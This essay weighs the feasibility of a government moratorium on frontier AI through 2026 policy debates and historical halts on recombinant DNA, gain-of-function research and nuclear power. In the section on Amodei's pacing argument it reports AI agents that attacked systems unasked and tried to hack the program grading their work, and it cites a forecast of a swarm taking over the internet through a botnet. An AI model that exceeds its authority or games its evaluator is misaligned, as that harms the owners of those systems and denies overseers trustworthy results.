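# A Temporary Government Moratorium on Frontier AI: Feasibility and Precedents

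## What a moratorium would stop and why people doubt it could work

A moratorium on frontier AI would be a temporary, government-ordered halt to work on AI systems at or near the highest level of general ability at a given time. A handful of private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build these systems. No government has yet stopped that work across the industry. People have argued publicly since March 2023 about whether one should, and in December 2026 a US senator called for an immediate halt.

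Some critics of such an order think officials cannot judge how much risk is too much when AI's effects are unknown. Some, often the same people, think no government has both the legal power to stop private research and the means to check that it has stopped.

A moratorium, or pause, differs from a ban in having a planned end, which is either a date or a condition that someone must meet. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the research group AI Futures Project, defines it more precisely as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. A pause is the bluntest form of pacing under that definition, though most people who talk about pacing in 2026 want to distinguish it from a pause.

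### The stages a halt could fall on

Making a frontier model starts with research. Engineers try changes to the model's design, data and training method in many small experiments, and keep what works. The next stage is the training run, the computation that produces the model. Its first and usually longest part is pre-training, in which many thousands of specialised chips process an enormous body of text and other data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts the data well. Further training on tasks and graded answers shapes its skills and behaviour. The company then tests the model for faults and for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help with a weapon, before releasing it to customers. Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference. Every stage uses compute, which means both the amount of calculation and the chips that supply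 it.

These stages no longer run in strict sequence, because companies use new models to help with the code and experiments for the next ones, sometimes before releasing them to customers. If this process came to need little or no human work, it would be recursive self-improvement, and fear of that drives much of the debate in 2026.

The effect of a halt depends on which stage of development it covers. An order against releases is comparatively easy to police because releases are public, but a company could still train larger models and use them in-house. A halt at the testing stage holds a model back until someone approves it. An order against large training runs applies earlier, but it still allows research on better methods, which companies could use as soon as the halt ended. Lifland and colleagues would close these gaps with a crude rule that they regard as a stopgap. During the pause,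 a company would have to use all its compute for inference for outside customers, leaving none for training or experiments. One of their longer-lasting options would let training continue but allow companies to automate AI research only with models that had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. Governments could also restrict data centres and chips, though a stop to new construction would not affect the machines already running.

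### The 2023 letter and Ng's reply

The public dispute began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute called on all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, it wrote, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium." The letter has 31,810 signatures.

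The Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a narrower pause than its reputation suggests. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that it did not mean to halt AI research in general or products already on the market, and that only a very small pool of actors could train systems more powerful than GPT-4 at all. Critics had complained that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The institute answered that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a system's power, so a pause could apply to runs above a set amount, usually called a compute threshold.

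It was much less clear how the pause would end. The letter set both a time limit and a test. Under the test, developers should build powerful systems only once "confident that their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable", and the larger a system's potential effects, the stronger that confidence should be. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, with independent audits, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". But the letter does not specify who would judge whether risks had become manageable, or whether training could resume after six months if they had not. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of compute, a system of audits and liability for harm, and it conceded in the FAQ that this work would take longer than six months. People also dispute whether any regulator could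 know enough to apply the test.

The institute cited limits on human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research (experiments that give an organism such as a virus new or stronger abilities) as proof that societies can restrain a technology. The FAQ added the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists set rules for work with recombinant DNA. These are mostly restraints on science that had not yet become a large business. Frontier AI was already a commercial race in 2023, so the examples are weaker evidence that it could be restrained than the institute supposed.

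No leading laboratory announced a pause in answer to the letter, and no government ordered a halt to training. In the same week, an advocacy group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to stop new GPT releases, which would have halted releases rather than training. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told an interviewer that AI was too important not to regulate, but Fortune (2023) reported no support from him for a moratorium. In 2025 the institute made a broader demand, for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, described the signatories as a coalition for a moratorium. "Moratorium" is the right word, although the statement says "prohibition", because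 the statement sets conditions for lifting the ban, however hard they may be to meet.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for his early work in deep learning, called the proposed six-month pause "a terrible idea" on Twitter and wrote that there was no realistic way to carry it out without government enforcement, Fortune (2023) reported. He thought enforcement would be even worse, because having governments pause emerging technologies they do not understand was anti-competitive, set "a terrible precedent" and was "awful innovation policy". Ng's *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (2023) added that a pause would slow valuable work and do little good, because six months is a small part of the decades it would take to reach AI that matches people at most tasks. A commentary from Brookings, the Washington think tank, accepted that companies and universities may set their own pace but argued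 that a US government moratorium would delay benefits in drug development, medical diagnosis and climate modelling.

Ng and the institute were closer on enforcement than the tone of their exchange suggests, since the institute had itself named governments as the fallback. They disagreed about whether a government halt would do more harm than the systems it stopped. On that question, Ng assumed that talk of losing control of AI was sensational and that human-level AI was decades away. The second assumption now looks much less plausible, but his point about precedent and his doubt about what governments understand do not depend on timelines. Neither side dwelt on a problem with the six-month length. The institute assured readers that the pause was too short for other countries to catch up, but a pause that short also leaves little time to build the institutions it was supposed to produce.

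### From pausing to pacing

Three years later, employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to prepare for a slowdown. Their short statement from July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later 1,171. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei. *Pacing the Frontier* says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that society may need "the option to buy time", and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories in effect accepted Ng's premise that voluntary restraint does not hold, but drew the opposite conclusion, that the government should prepare a way to slow AI development.

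What they asked for was modest. Some news outlets ran the story as a call for a slowdown, as in ABC13 Houston's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). The signatories requested government support for an international effort to develop the tools to slow down, tools which they said the world lacks. Lifland and colleagues, writing a week later, thought the US government could already make American companies pace their work with essentially no further preparation, although preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. Both can be right. A complete stop is simple to describe and fairly simple to check, whereas a slowdown that spares safety work and customers needs measurements, auditors and rules that hardly exist yet. (Legal power is a separate matter.)

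In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development around the summer. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers). That is a personal forecast, though the incident did happen. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common standards and limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian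 governments. He specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Amodei's view of the 2023 letter differs from Ng's. He wrote that a pause made little sense then because there was nothing useful to do with the time. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, and he compared studying them for such risks to studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He argues that current models show the faults researchers need to study, so an extra year or two would now be useful. This is a serious argument for delay, and supporters of a moratorium could use it about as well as Amodei can.

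The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss and Elon Musk back calls to put brakes on* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk had backed him by 13 September. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. He welcomed a federal framework but said the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, listed the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump.

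### Voluntary duties and a call for an order

The government's own answer was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company signed. They agreed to build internal controls, let independent auditors check whether their systems work as intended, and keep their tools from hacking into other systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also lists oversight by company boards. On 3 December officials and companies agreed on deadlines for four of the Accord's goals. The companies are to hire their auditors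 by 31 December, and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

All of this is non-binding, and the reported terms include no duty to halt anything. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the message as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Still, auditors with real access would give a later government some of the monitoring it would need to enforce a halt.

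The public wants to go further than the Accord, though it is hard to tell how much further. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73% worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. A Quinnipiac poll found 91% in favour of safety guardrails. None of these results measures support for a government order to stop development, which is a stronger step than slowing it.

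At the end of November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable." He argued that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits are large, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He nevertheless asked Congress for a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

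Anthropic also put off pre-training its next model until at least January, citing safety and security (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", and *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work. The company will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones, a period that could grow (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). Fourteen days is about a twentieth of the nine months that Lifland and colleagues had in mind. The delay to pre-training is a small moratorium. It shows that a company can stop a training run when it wants to, but it is little evidence that an industry would, because no rival has to wait.

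Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports a later post on X in which Amodei said he would be open to a verifiable pause if it were "truly global" and included China, though he thought that unlikely. Much of his case against a pause therefore depends on rivalry with China. Some politicians distrust the whole effort. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, replied that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them.

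In an interview for *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026), Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, went much further and called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building new data centres and selling powerful chips to China. Her wider plan includes an AI Bill of Rights, according to *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects* (McNamara, 2026). She also wants a joint congressional committee modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946, and she describes that committee as the first step (Slotkin, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has also called on his colleagues to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, Newsweek reports. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, so these proposals will at least get a hearing. But the governance specialist Nuala O'Connor told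 Newsweek it was uncertain whether any legal mechanism exists for an industry-wide federal pause. She expected narrower measures, such as product liability and tighter export controls.

Governments have halted other technologies, and a few have acted against particular AI systems. Asking the same six questions about each case makes it possible to compare them with one another and with Slotkin's proposal.

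1. Who ordered the halt? It may have been a legislature, an agency, a court or a funder, and sometimes the researchers stopped themselves before anyone told them to.
2. By what legal lever? A lever is the specific power that makes an activity stop. A condition on a grant binds only those who take the money, while a licence requirement binds everyone who needs the licence.
3. What did the halt cover, and which neighbouring activities went on?
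4. On what evidence did it rest? An accident that has already happened persuades people in a way that a forecast does not, and the case for halting frontier AI is still largely a forecast.
5. What was the exit condition? The 2023 letter had both a date and a test, with no rule for the case where they disagreed.
6. What happened? The activity may have stopped, moved abroad or carried on under another name, and if it resumed, it may or may not have been safer.

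## Biology research paused through its funder: recombinant DNA and gain-of-function

Molecular biologists themselves called for a pause on some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. The pause lasted seven months, until the Asilomar conference, which the Future of Life Institute cited in 2023 as evidence that societies can restrain a technology. The biologists' main US funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then replaced the pause with rules for anyone who took its money. In 2014 the US government used its control of research money again, to pause experiments that might make certain viruses more dangerous.

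*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes how the technique works. A researcher removes a small loop of DNA, called a plasmid, from a bacterium and cuts it open with an enzyme. Enzymes also cut the DNA of another species into fragments. The "sticky" ends of these fragments attach to the open ends of the loop, and another enzyme seals the joins. The researcher then puts the enlarged loop into a living bacterium, which copies the foreign genes as it multiplies and may also make what they code for, such as insulin.

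The usual host for recombinant DNA was *E. coli*. Strains of it live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. Although nobody had seen it happen, biologists feared that a laboratory bacterium with a toxin gene or a piece of a tumour virus might infect a worker and spread, or pass the new gene on.

### The Berg letter and Asilomar

*Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's paper for a national bioethics commission, traces the alarm over recombinant DNA to 1971. Paul Berg, a molecular biologist at Stanford, planned to splice DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria. An instructor at a summer course heard about the plan and phoned to talk him out of it, and Berg dropped the experiment. By 1973 other researchers were splicing genes in bacteria, and scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the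 risk. The academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

The committee published its advice in July 1974 as an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), usually called the Berg letter. Its eleven signatories asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. The first was building plasmids that could give bacteria a toxin gene or antibiotic resistance they did not already have. The second was linking DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or similar self-copying DNA. The signatories asked colleagues only to think carefully before splicing other animal DNA into bacteria.

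They admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the deferral would hold back some worthwhile research. It was to last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. They also asked for an international meeting early the next year, which in practice gave the pause an end date. Nobody had the power to enforce the pause, but Cook-Deegan knows of no violation.

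Berg's committee invited 150 people to that meeting, at Asilomar in California in February 1975, 60 of them from outside the United States. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) records that the participants agreed most of the work should go ahead behind suitable barriers. They kept a shorter list of experiments on hold, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of a culture that could make something harmful. The 10-litre limit was a crude proxy for danger, much as a compute threshold is for AI, but a scientist could tell whether an experiment crossed it just by measuring the volume.

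### Rules without a measured hazard

The organisers wrote that they did not know how likely the feared dangers were to occur, a problem AI regulators would recognise. They instead ranked experiments by how bad the result could plausibly be and required stronger barriers for the worse ones. This took much less knowledge than estimating probabilities. For example, biologists already had reason to think that primate DNA was more likely than plant DNA to carry viruses that infect people, and that was enough to put primate DNA at a higher risk level. The Asilomar scheme had four levels, from minimal risk, which required lab coats and no eating at the bench, to high risk, which required air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air.

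NIH's new advisory committee adopted the draft Asilomar statement as interim rules on the day the conference ended. On 23 June 1976 NIH (1976) issued full, stricter guidelines. Singer, who had helped to organise Asilomar, explains that they combined two kinds of barrier. Physical containment ran from P1, standard good practice, to P4, an isolated facility. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3 and relied on weakening the bacterium or the plasmid so that it would not survive outside the laboratory. EK2 required that no more than about one in a hundred million of a system's genetic markers survive outside special laboratory conditions. EK3 also required researchers to confirm this with tests in animals, including humans or other primates. The table gives the containment levels for experiments that used a mixture of all the fragments from an organism's DNA.

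| Source of the foreign DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that exchange genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 and EK1 |
| Plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Birds | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |
| Highly dangerous pathogens | Not permitted |

A researcher who purified a fragment to 99% and showed that it held no harmful genes could move down one step on one of the two containment scales. NIH set the levels high at first and meant to lower them only on substantial evidence. Nobody had an EK3 system by January 1977, so researchers working on primate DNA had to use one of the few P4 laboratories.

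The scheme depended on biologists being able to test the barriers, by counting how many weakened bacteria survived, even though they could not yet measure the hazards. Ranking experiments by danger was still guesswork. Science for the People, a radical scientists' group, argued in *Current Opinion* (1976) that the line between more and less dangerous experiments was subjective, and that if it was wrong, the "less dangerous" work was the greater threat because it went on with almost no physical barriers. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director who issued the guidelines, came to think they were too cautious. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he regretted that the molecular biologists had not consulted more experts on infection, who knew how unlikely it was that K-12, the weak laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could cause an epidemic.

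### The Cambridge moratorium

In Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the city council rather than a funder paused some of the research. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for the riskier experiments, and some of its own biologists objected. On 7 July 1976, two weeks after NIH published its guidelines, the council voted 5-4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work at the P3 and P4 containment levels, Science for the People reported. Experiments at lower levels continued. The council extended the halt by four months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*.

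It also asked for a citizens' review board. In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager told the council he had decided against a board with advocates from each side. He appointed residents instead, among them a physician, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. None had done biological research. According to a fiftieth-anniversary article in Cambridge Day (2026), they met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would. The board unanimously recommended letting the work go ahead under the NIH rules, with some additions.

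The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology*, which the council passed by nine votes to none on 7 February 1977, covered every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever funded it. It banned experiments that required stricter containment than P3 (physical) with EK2 (biological). Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their facility. Mayor Alfred Vellucci had wanted a complete ban. Councillor Barbara Ackerman thought the city could not stop the research and that scientists would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town (quoted by Dalton in *City Council Approves DNA Research*).

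A board of laypeople judged a disputed technical risk in a few months, and its conclusion has held up well. This is evidence that non-specialists can set such rules, though the board had existing federal safeguards to endorse. Frontier AI does not yet have equivalent safeguards that most experts accept.

### What bound private companies

NIH could enforce its guidelines only on recipients of its funding. Other federal agencies adopted them for the research they funded, and most companies complied voluntarily, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982). The gap in enforcement looked small in 1976 because there was little private recombinant DNA research. Companies also had a reason to be wary of submitting work for NIH review, since the agency had limited means of protecting their trade secrets.

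A committee of federal agencies concluded in 1977 that covering all recombinant DNA research in the country would take a statute, and Fredrickson counts twelve bills in that Congress. Proposals included licences for researchers and laboratories, and a total moratorium until a risk assessment was completed. Scientists were fairly indifferent until they read the penalty clauses, and then they lobbied hard. Two major bills, S. 1217 and H.R. 11192, got through committee in the Senate and House, but neither reached the floor. Congress did not act on a later bill that would only have required companies and other privately funded laboratories to notify the government of their work. The administration instead asked regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration to use powers they already had.

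Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, asked a court to halt all recombinant DNA research, and a second suit tried to block a planned NIH study of the risk. In March 1978 a judge refused to block the study. If the second suit had succeeded, it would have stopped the government from gathering evidence that could justify keeping or relaxing the rules. Anyone drafting a halt on AI would have to decide early on whether research into the danger may continue, since some of that research needs capable models.

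Cambridge did bind companies. In 1981 the city council extended its ordinance to large-scale commercial work and made firms share the cost of an enforcement staff, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. The genetic engineering company Biogen opened there in 1983 anyway, and 130 biotechnology companies now hold city permits. In MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, the historian Robin Scheffler argues that local regulation gave firms, lenders and property developers the certainty they needed to build. But by then the rules allowed the work, so his argument supports clear regulation and is little evidence of how a company would respond to an order to stop.

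### Breaches, and a slow relaxation

Cook-Deegan found two real breaches of the NIH guidelines. One occurred early in 1977, when laboratories were racing to be first to clone a mammalian gene. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that NIH's committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. He didn't understand the difference when he started but, by Cook-Deegan's account, learned of it on 4 February, about four weeks before he confirmed that the cloning had worked. He destroyed the bacteria in March and repeated the work with a certified plasmid that was technically inferior and less safe. A reporter at *Science* made the breach public in September, and investigators took no further action. The case was still affecting a patent lawsuit twenty years later.

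A funder can severely punish people who expect to need its money again. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, deliberately broke the rules on recombinant DNA by putting it into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He also violated the rules that protect human subjects, which was more serious. He resigned as head of his department, lost several grants, and for three years had to attach the investigators' report to his applications for NIH funding. A third case, at Harvard, involved only missing paperwork, but the scientist still lost five months of funding for his recombinant DNA work.

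Fredrickson wrote that the guidelines needed revision within six months but stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years because NIH had not included a procedure for changing them. The revised version, in force from January 1979, exempted many experiments and lowered the containment levels for others. In January 1980 NIH relaxed the rules for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the host in about 80% of all studies, and in July 1981 it exempted work with that strain. Two scientists proposed that year to make the guidelines entirely voluntary, but the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep a simpler version compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. Nobody has traced a public health crisis to the research since. This suggests that the hazard was low, but the early caution may still have been justified, because biologists in 1974 had no way of knowing that.

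### The gain-of-function pause

Gain-of-function research, in the broad sense the U.S. Government (2014) used, includes much ordinary biology. The dispute is about the small share of experiments that could make a germ deadlier or help it spread. In 2011, two studies produced bird flu that could pass between ferrets through the air, which the original virus could not. Researchers began a voluntary moratorium on such work in early 2012. Discover reported that federal laboratories had a series of safety failures in 2014, some involving anthrax.

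On 17 October 2014 the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for projects reasonably expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible by the respiratory route, in mammals. All three viruses spread through the air and can cause pandemics. Work under government contracts stopped, but officials could only "encourage" scientists with existing grants or private money to pause voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could exempt research urgently necessary for public health or national security. Under NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, scientists could still apply for funding.

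NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause. The pause eventually affected 21, and 10 of those, on influenza or MERS, later received exemptions, Francis Collins, then NIH's director, told the New York Times (figures relayed in Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*). So the government decided that nearly half of the projects it had stopped as dangerous were important enough to resume. Each exemption may have been sensible on its own. A halt on AI with a national security exception would face the same pressure to grant exemptions, and probably more of it, since the military wants the most capable systems.

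The pause was to end when the government adopted a new policy. Officials hoped to do this in under a year, but it took more than three, until December 2017. The new policy required an extra review by the Department of Health and Human Services before an agency could fund work likely to create or use a pathogen with enhanced potential to cause a pandemic. Cambridge's three-month halt had likewise lasted seven months. Ending a halt when a policy or review is finished avoids setting an arbitrary date, but the people doing that work then determine how long the halt lasts.

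Defining the forbidden research was harder in 2014 than in 1974. The Berg letter had mostly listed ingredients, such as toxin genes and tumour virus DNA, which a scientist knows before starting. The 2014 definition depended on whether a result was "reasonably anticipated", but people run experiments partly because they cannot predict the result. NIH had to write to the leaders of the 18 projects and ask them to judge whether the pause applied to their own work. Funding agencies settled unclear cases one at a time. The pause did not cover computer modelling or work on isolated genes that did not produce a live virus. Researchers could continue monitoring natural flu strains unless the work involved altering them in a way that made them more dangerous. A law that restricted AI models based on what they can do would have a similar weakness, because developers often learn what a model can do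 only after training it.

### The 2025 order and the limits of funding

On 5 May 2025, President Trump issued an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It told agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the White House science office had written a new oversight policy, due within 120 days. The order still defines the research by its outcome, but it covers any infectious agent or toxin that can cause disease, whereas the 2014 pause covered only three viruses. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

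The order does far less about research that receives no federal money. Officials had 180 days to produce a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" it, and to propose legislation wherever they lacked the authority. The president wanted to stop this research everywhere but could suspend only the federally funded part. Congress had first failed to cover the rest half a century earlier. In June 2025 NIH told its grantees to search their projects for work that met the definition. Officials missed the September deadline for the new policy.

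Cook-Deegan gives in vitro fertilisation as an example of a field that could do without the government's money. From 1980 the United States in effect refused to fund research on it, because the board that had to approve such research no longer existed. Researchers with federal grants mostly respected the ban, but the others carried on out of sight in private centres, which paid for the work with patients' fees and donations. Congress's technology office observed in 1988 that the refusal had removed the government's most direct means of influencing the field.

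### Asilomar as a model for AI

Frontier AI companies resemble the fertility clinics much more than the biologists of 1974. They get their money from investors and customers, so a halt on federal research grants would barely affect them. A government could attach conditions to its own AI contracts, but a company that valued its next model more than the contract could give up the contract.

The other conditions that helped at Asilomar are mostly missing for AI too. The people who could do the experiments formed a small community, and one agency funded most of the American work. Berg and colleagues noted in 1975 that the research had no practical application yet. Even so, by the spring of 1976 the agreements were "losing their hold on the scientists", Fredrickson recalled, which was one reason he would not delay the guidelines. The San Francisco breach came within a year, during a race to clone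 a commercially valuable gene. Cook-Deegan, who on the whole judges the recombinant DNA rules a remarkable success, thought scientists would hold position "for a few laps under the caution flag" but would not accept a permanent limit on their speed.

Berg later doubted that the model would transfer. He wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that most recombinant DNA researchers in the 1970s had worked in public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many scientists now worked for companies that put commercial considerations first. He was thinking of genetics, but his point applies more strongly to AI.

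Among Asilomar's critics at the time, the biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought NIH had an irreconcilable conflict of interest in regulating research that it funded, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Science for the People wanted a national moratorium that also covered industry and the military, before investment in the technology grew any larger. The group was probably right about the timing, since Congress came closest to regulating private work in 1977 and 1978, when hardly any companies stood to lose from it. In AI, many companies have had money at stake for years.

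Fredrickson drew the opposite lesson. He thought the scientists' first response had been honourable and that politicians and campaigners overreacted later. He wrote that uncertainty about a risk is a compelling reason for caution, and that scientists who face it again must begin in the same way. I find this persuasive as advice to researchers, and it is the best argument for using Asilomar as a precedent.

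The pause also gave biologists time for a specific task. At Asilomar they realised that they could breed bacteria unable to survive outside the laboratory, and NIH certified the first of these within two years. Amodei complained that AI researchers had no comparable task to do during the pause proposed in the 2023 letter. If they have one now, a short halt could achieve something similar, but a government would need a means other than research funding to make the companies take part.

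## Nuclear power: state monopoly, then a halt with a condition for ending it

NIH had little power over anyone who did not want its money. The US government began with much more control over nuclear energy, because it owned almost everything the technology needed. Congress gave up that monopoly in 1954 and let private companies build reactors under licence. In 1976 California halted new reactors in the state until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste, and the halt is still in force.

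### Control through ownership

Reactors and atomic bombs both rely on a chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release particles that split more atoms. Very few materials can sustain one well enough for a bomb. The main two are plutonium, which is made in reactors, and uranium enriched in the isotope 235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Producing either takes large, expensive plants, so a company with excellent physicists but neither material could not build a bomb.

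The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* therefore made a new federal body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the owner of all fissionable material in the country and of every plant that could produce it in quantity. Previous owners of the material received compensation. Private parties could still own ordinary uranium and thorium, but they needed a licence to transfer or export more than trivial amounts of mined ore. The Act also prohibited taking part in producing fissionable material abroad, and it allowed the death penalty for passing on secret data with intent to injure the United States.

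Researchers were partly exempt from the monopoly. A private laboratory could own equipment for making fissionable material if, in the AEC's opinion, the equipment could not produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The AEC also had to supply material for independent research, but never enough for one applicant to build a weapon. These limits were workable because physicists knew roughly how much material a bomb needed. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous AI model would need, though advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce and hard to make.

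Congress imposed these controls while admitting that atomic energy was "a field in which unknown factors are involved" and that it would have to revise the law. So not knowing a technology's effects did not stop Congress from controlling it strictly. But the Act is otherwise a poor model for a halt on AI. The government had developed the technology itself during the war and had few private owners to displace. It also kept making bombs, so only private work stopped. The joint committee that Slotkin wants to copy oversaw a government programme, whereas hers would have to deal with companies that already own the technology.

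### Private reactors under licence

The monopoly lasted eight years. Rivalry with the Soviet Union was a reason for creating it and, by 1954, a reason for ending it, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010). Officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would be first to develop civilian nuclear power. Thomas Murray, a member of the AEC, warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" and thought that countries short of energy would side with the Soviet Union if it won that race. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* therefore let companies own reactors under AEC licences and gave them access to much of the technical data. The government kept ownership of the fuel until a 1964 law changed this but left its power to regulate the fuel intact, according to notes to the federal code reproduced on the website CustomsMobile.

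The AEC had to license reactors before anyone understood them well. Its staff lacked good data on how steel would hold up inside a reactor, for example, and could not write standards to fit every design, so they judged applications one at a time. A company got a construction permit if there was "reasonable assurance" that its plant would pose no undue risk, and the AEC decided on an operating licence after the company had built the plant. In 1956 the chairman of the AEC's panel of outside safety experts told Congress that deciding whether the hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment." In 1972 the AEC still had no satisfactory way to estimate the probability of a severe accident.

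This is decent evidence that regulators can work without a measured risk threshold, as NIH did with recombinant DNA. But the AEC's judgment was not independent, because Congress had also told it to promote the industry. In 1956 it granted a permit for an experimental type of reactor in Michigan despite its own panel's reservations. Critics saw the dual role as a conflict of interest, and in 1974 Congress moved safety regulation to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

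### California's condition

Reactors produce spent fuel that stays radioactive for thousands of years. Utilities kept it in pools of water at their plants. They had designed the pools for short-term storage because they expected to reprocess the fuel. When reprocessing did not develop as planned, the pools began to fill. In 1970 the AEC announced plans for a permanent store in an abandoned salt mine near Lyons, Kansas, without studying the geology thoroughly. The state geologist objected, and by 1972 it was clear that the site's critics were right.

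California already required utilities to obtain a certificate from its Energy Commission before building any power plant. The 1976 law barred the commission from certifying a new nuclear plant until it found that the federal government had approved "a demonstrated technology or means" for permanently disposing of high-level waste, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development* (1983) records. The state legislature would then have 100 legislative days to reject the finding. The law exempted four reactors by name, two at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre, according to the text in LegalFix's *Section 25524.2*.

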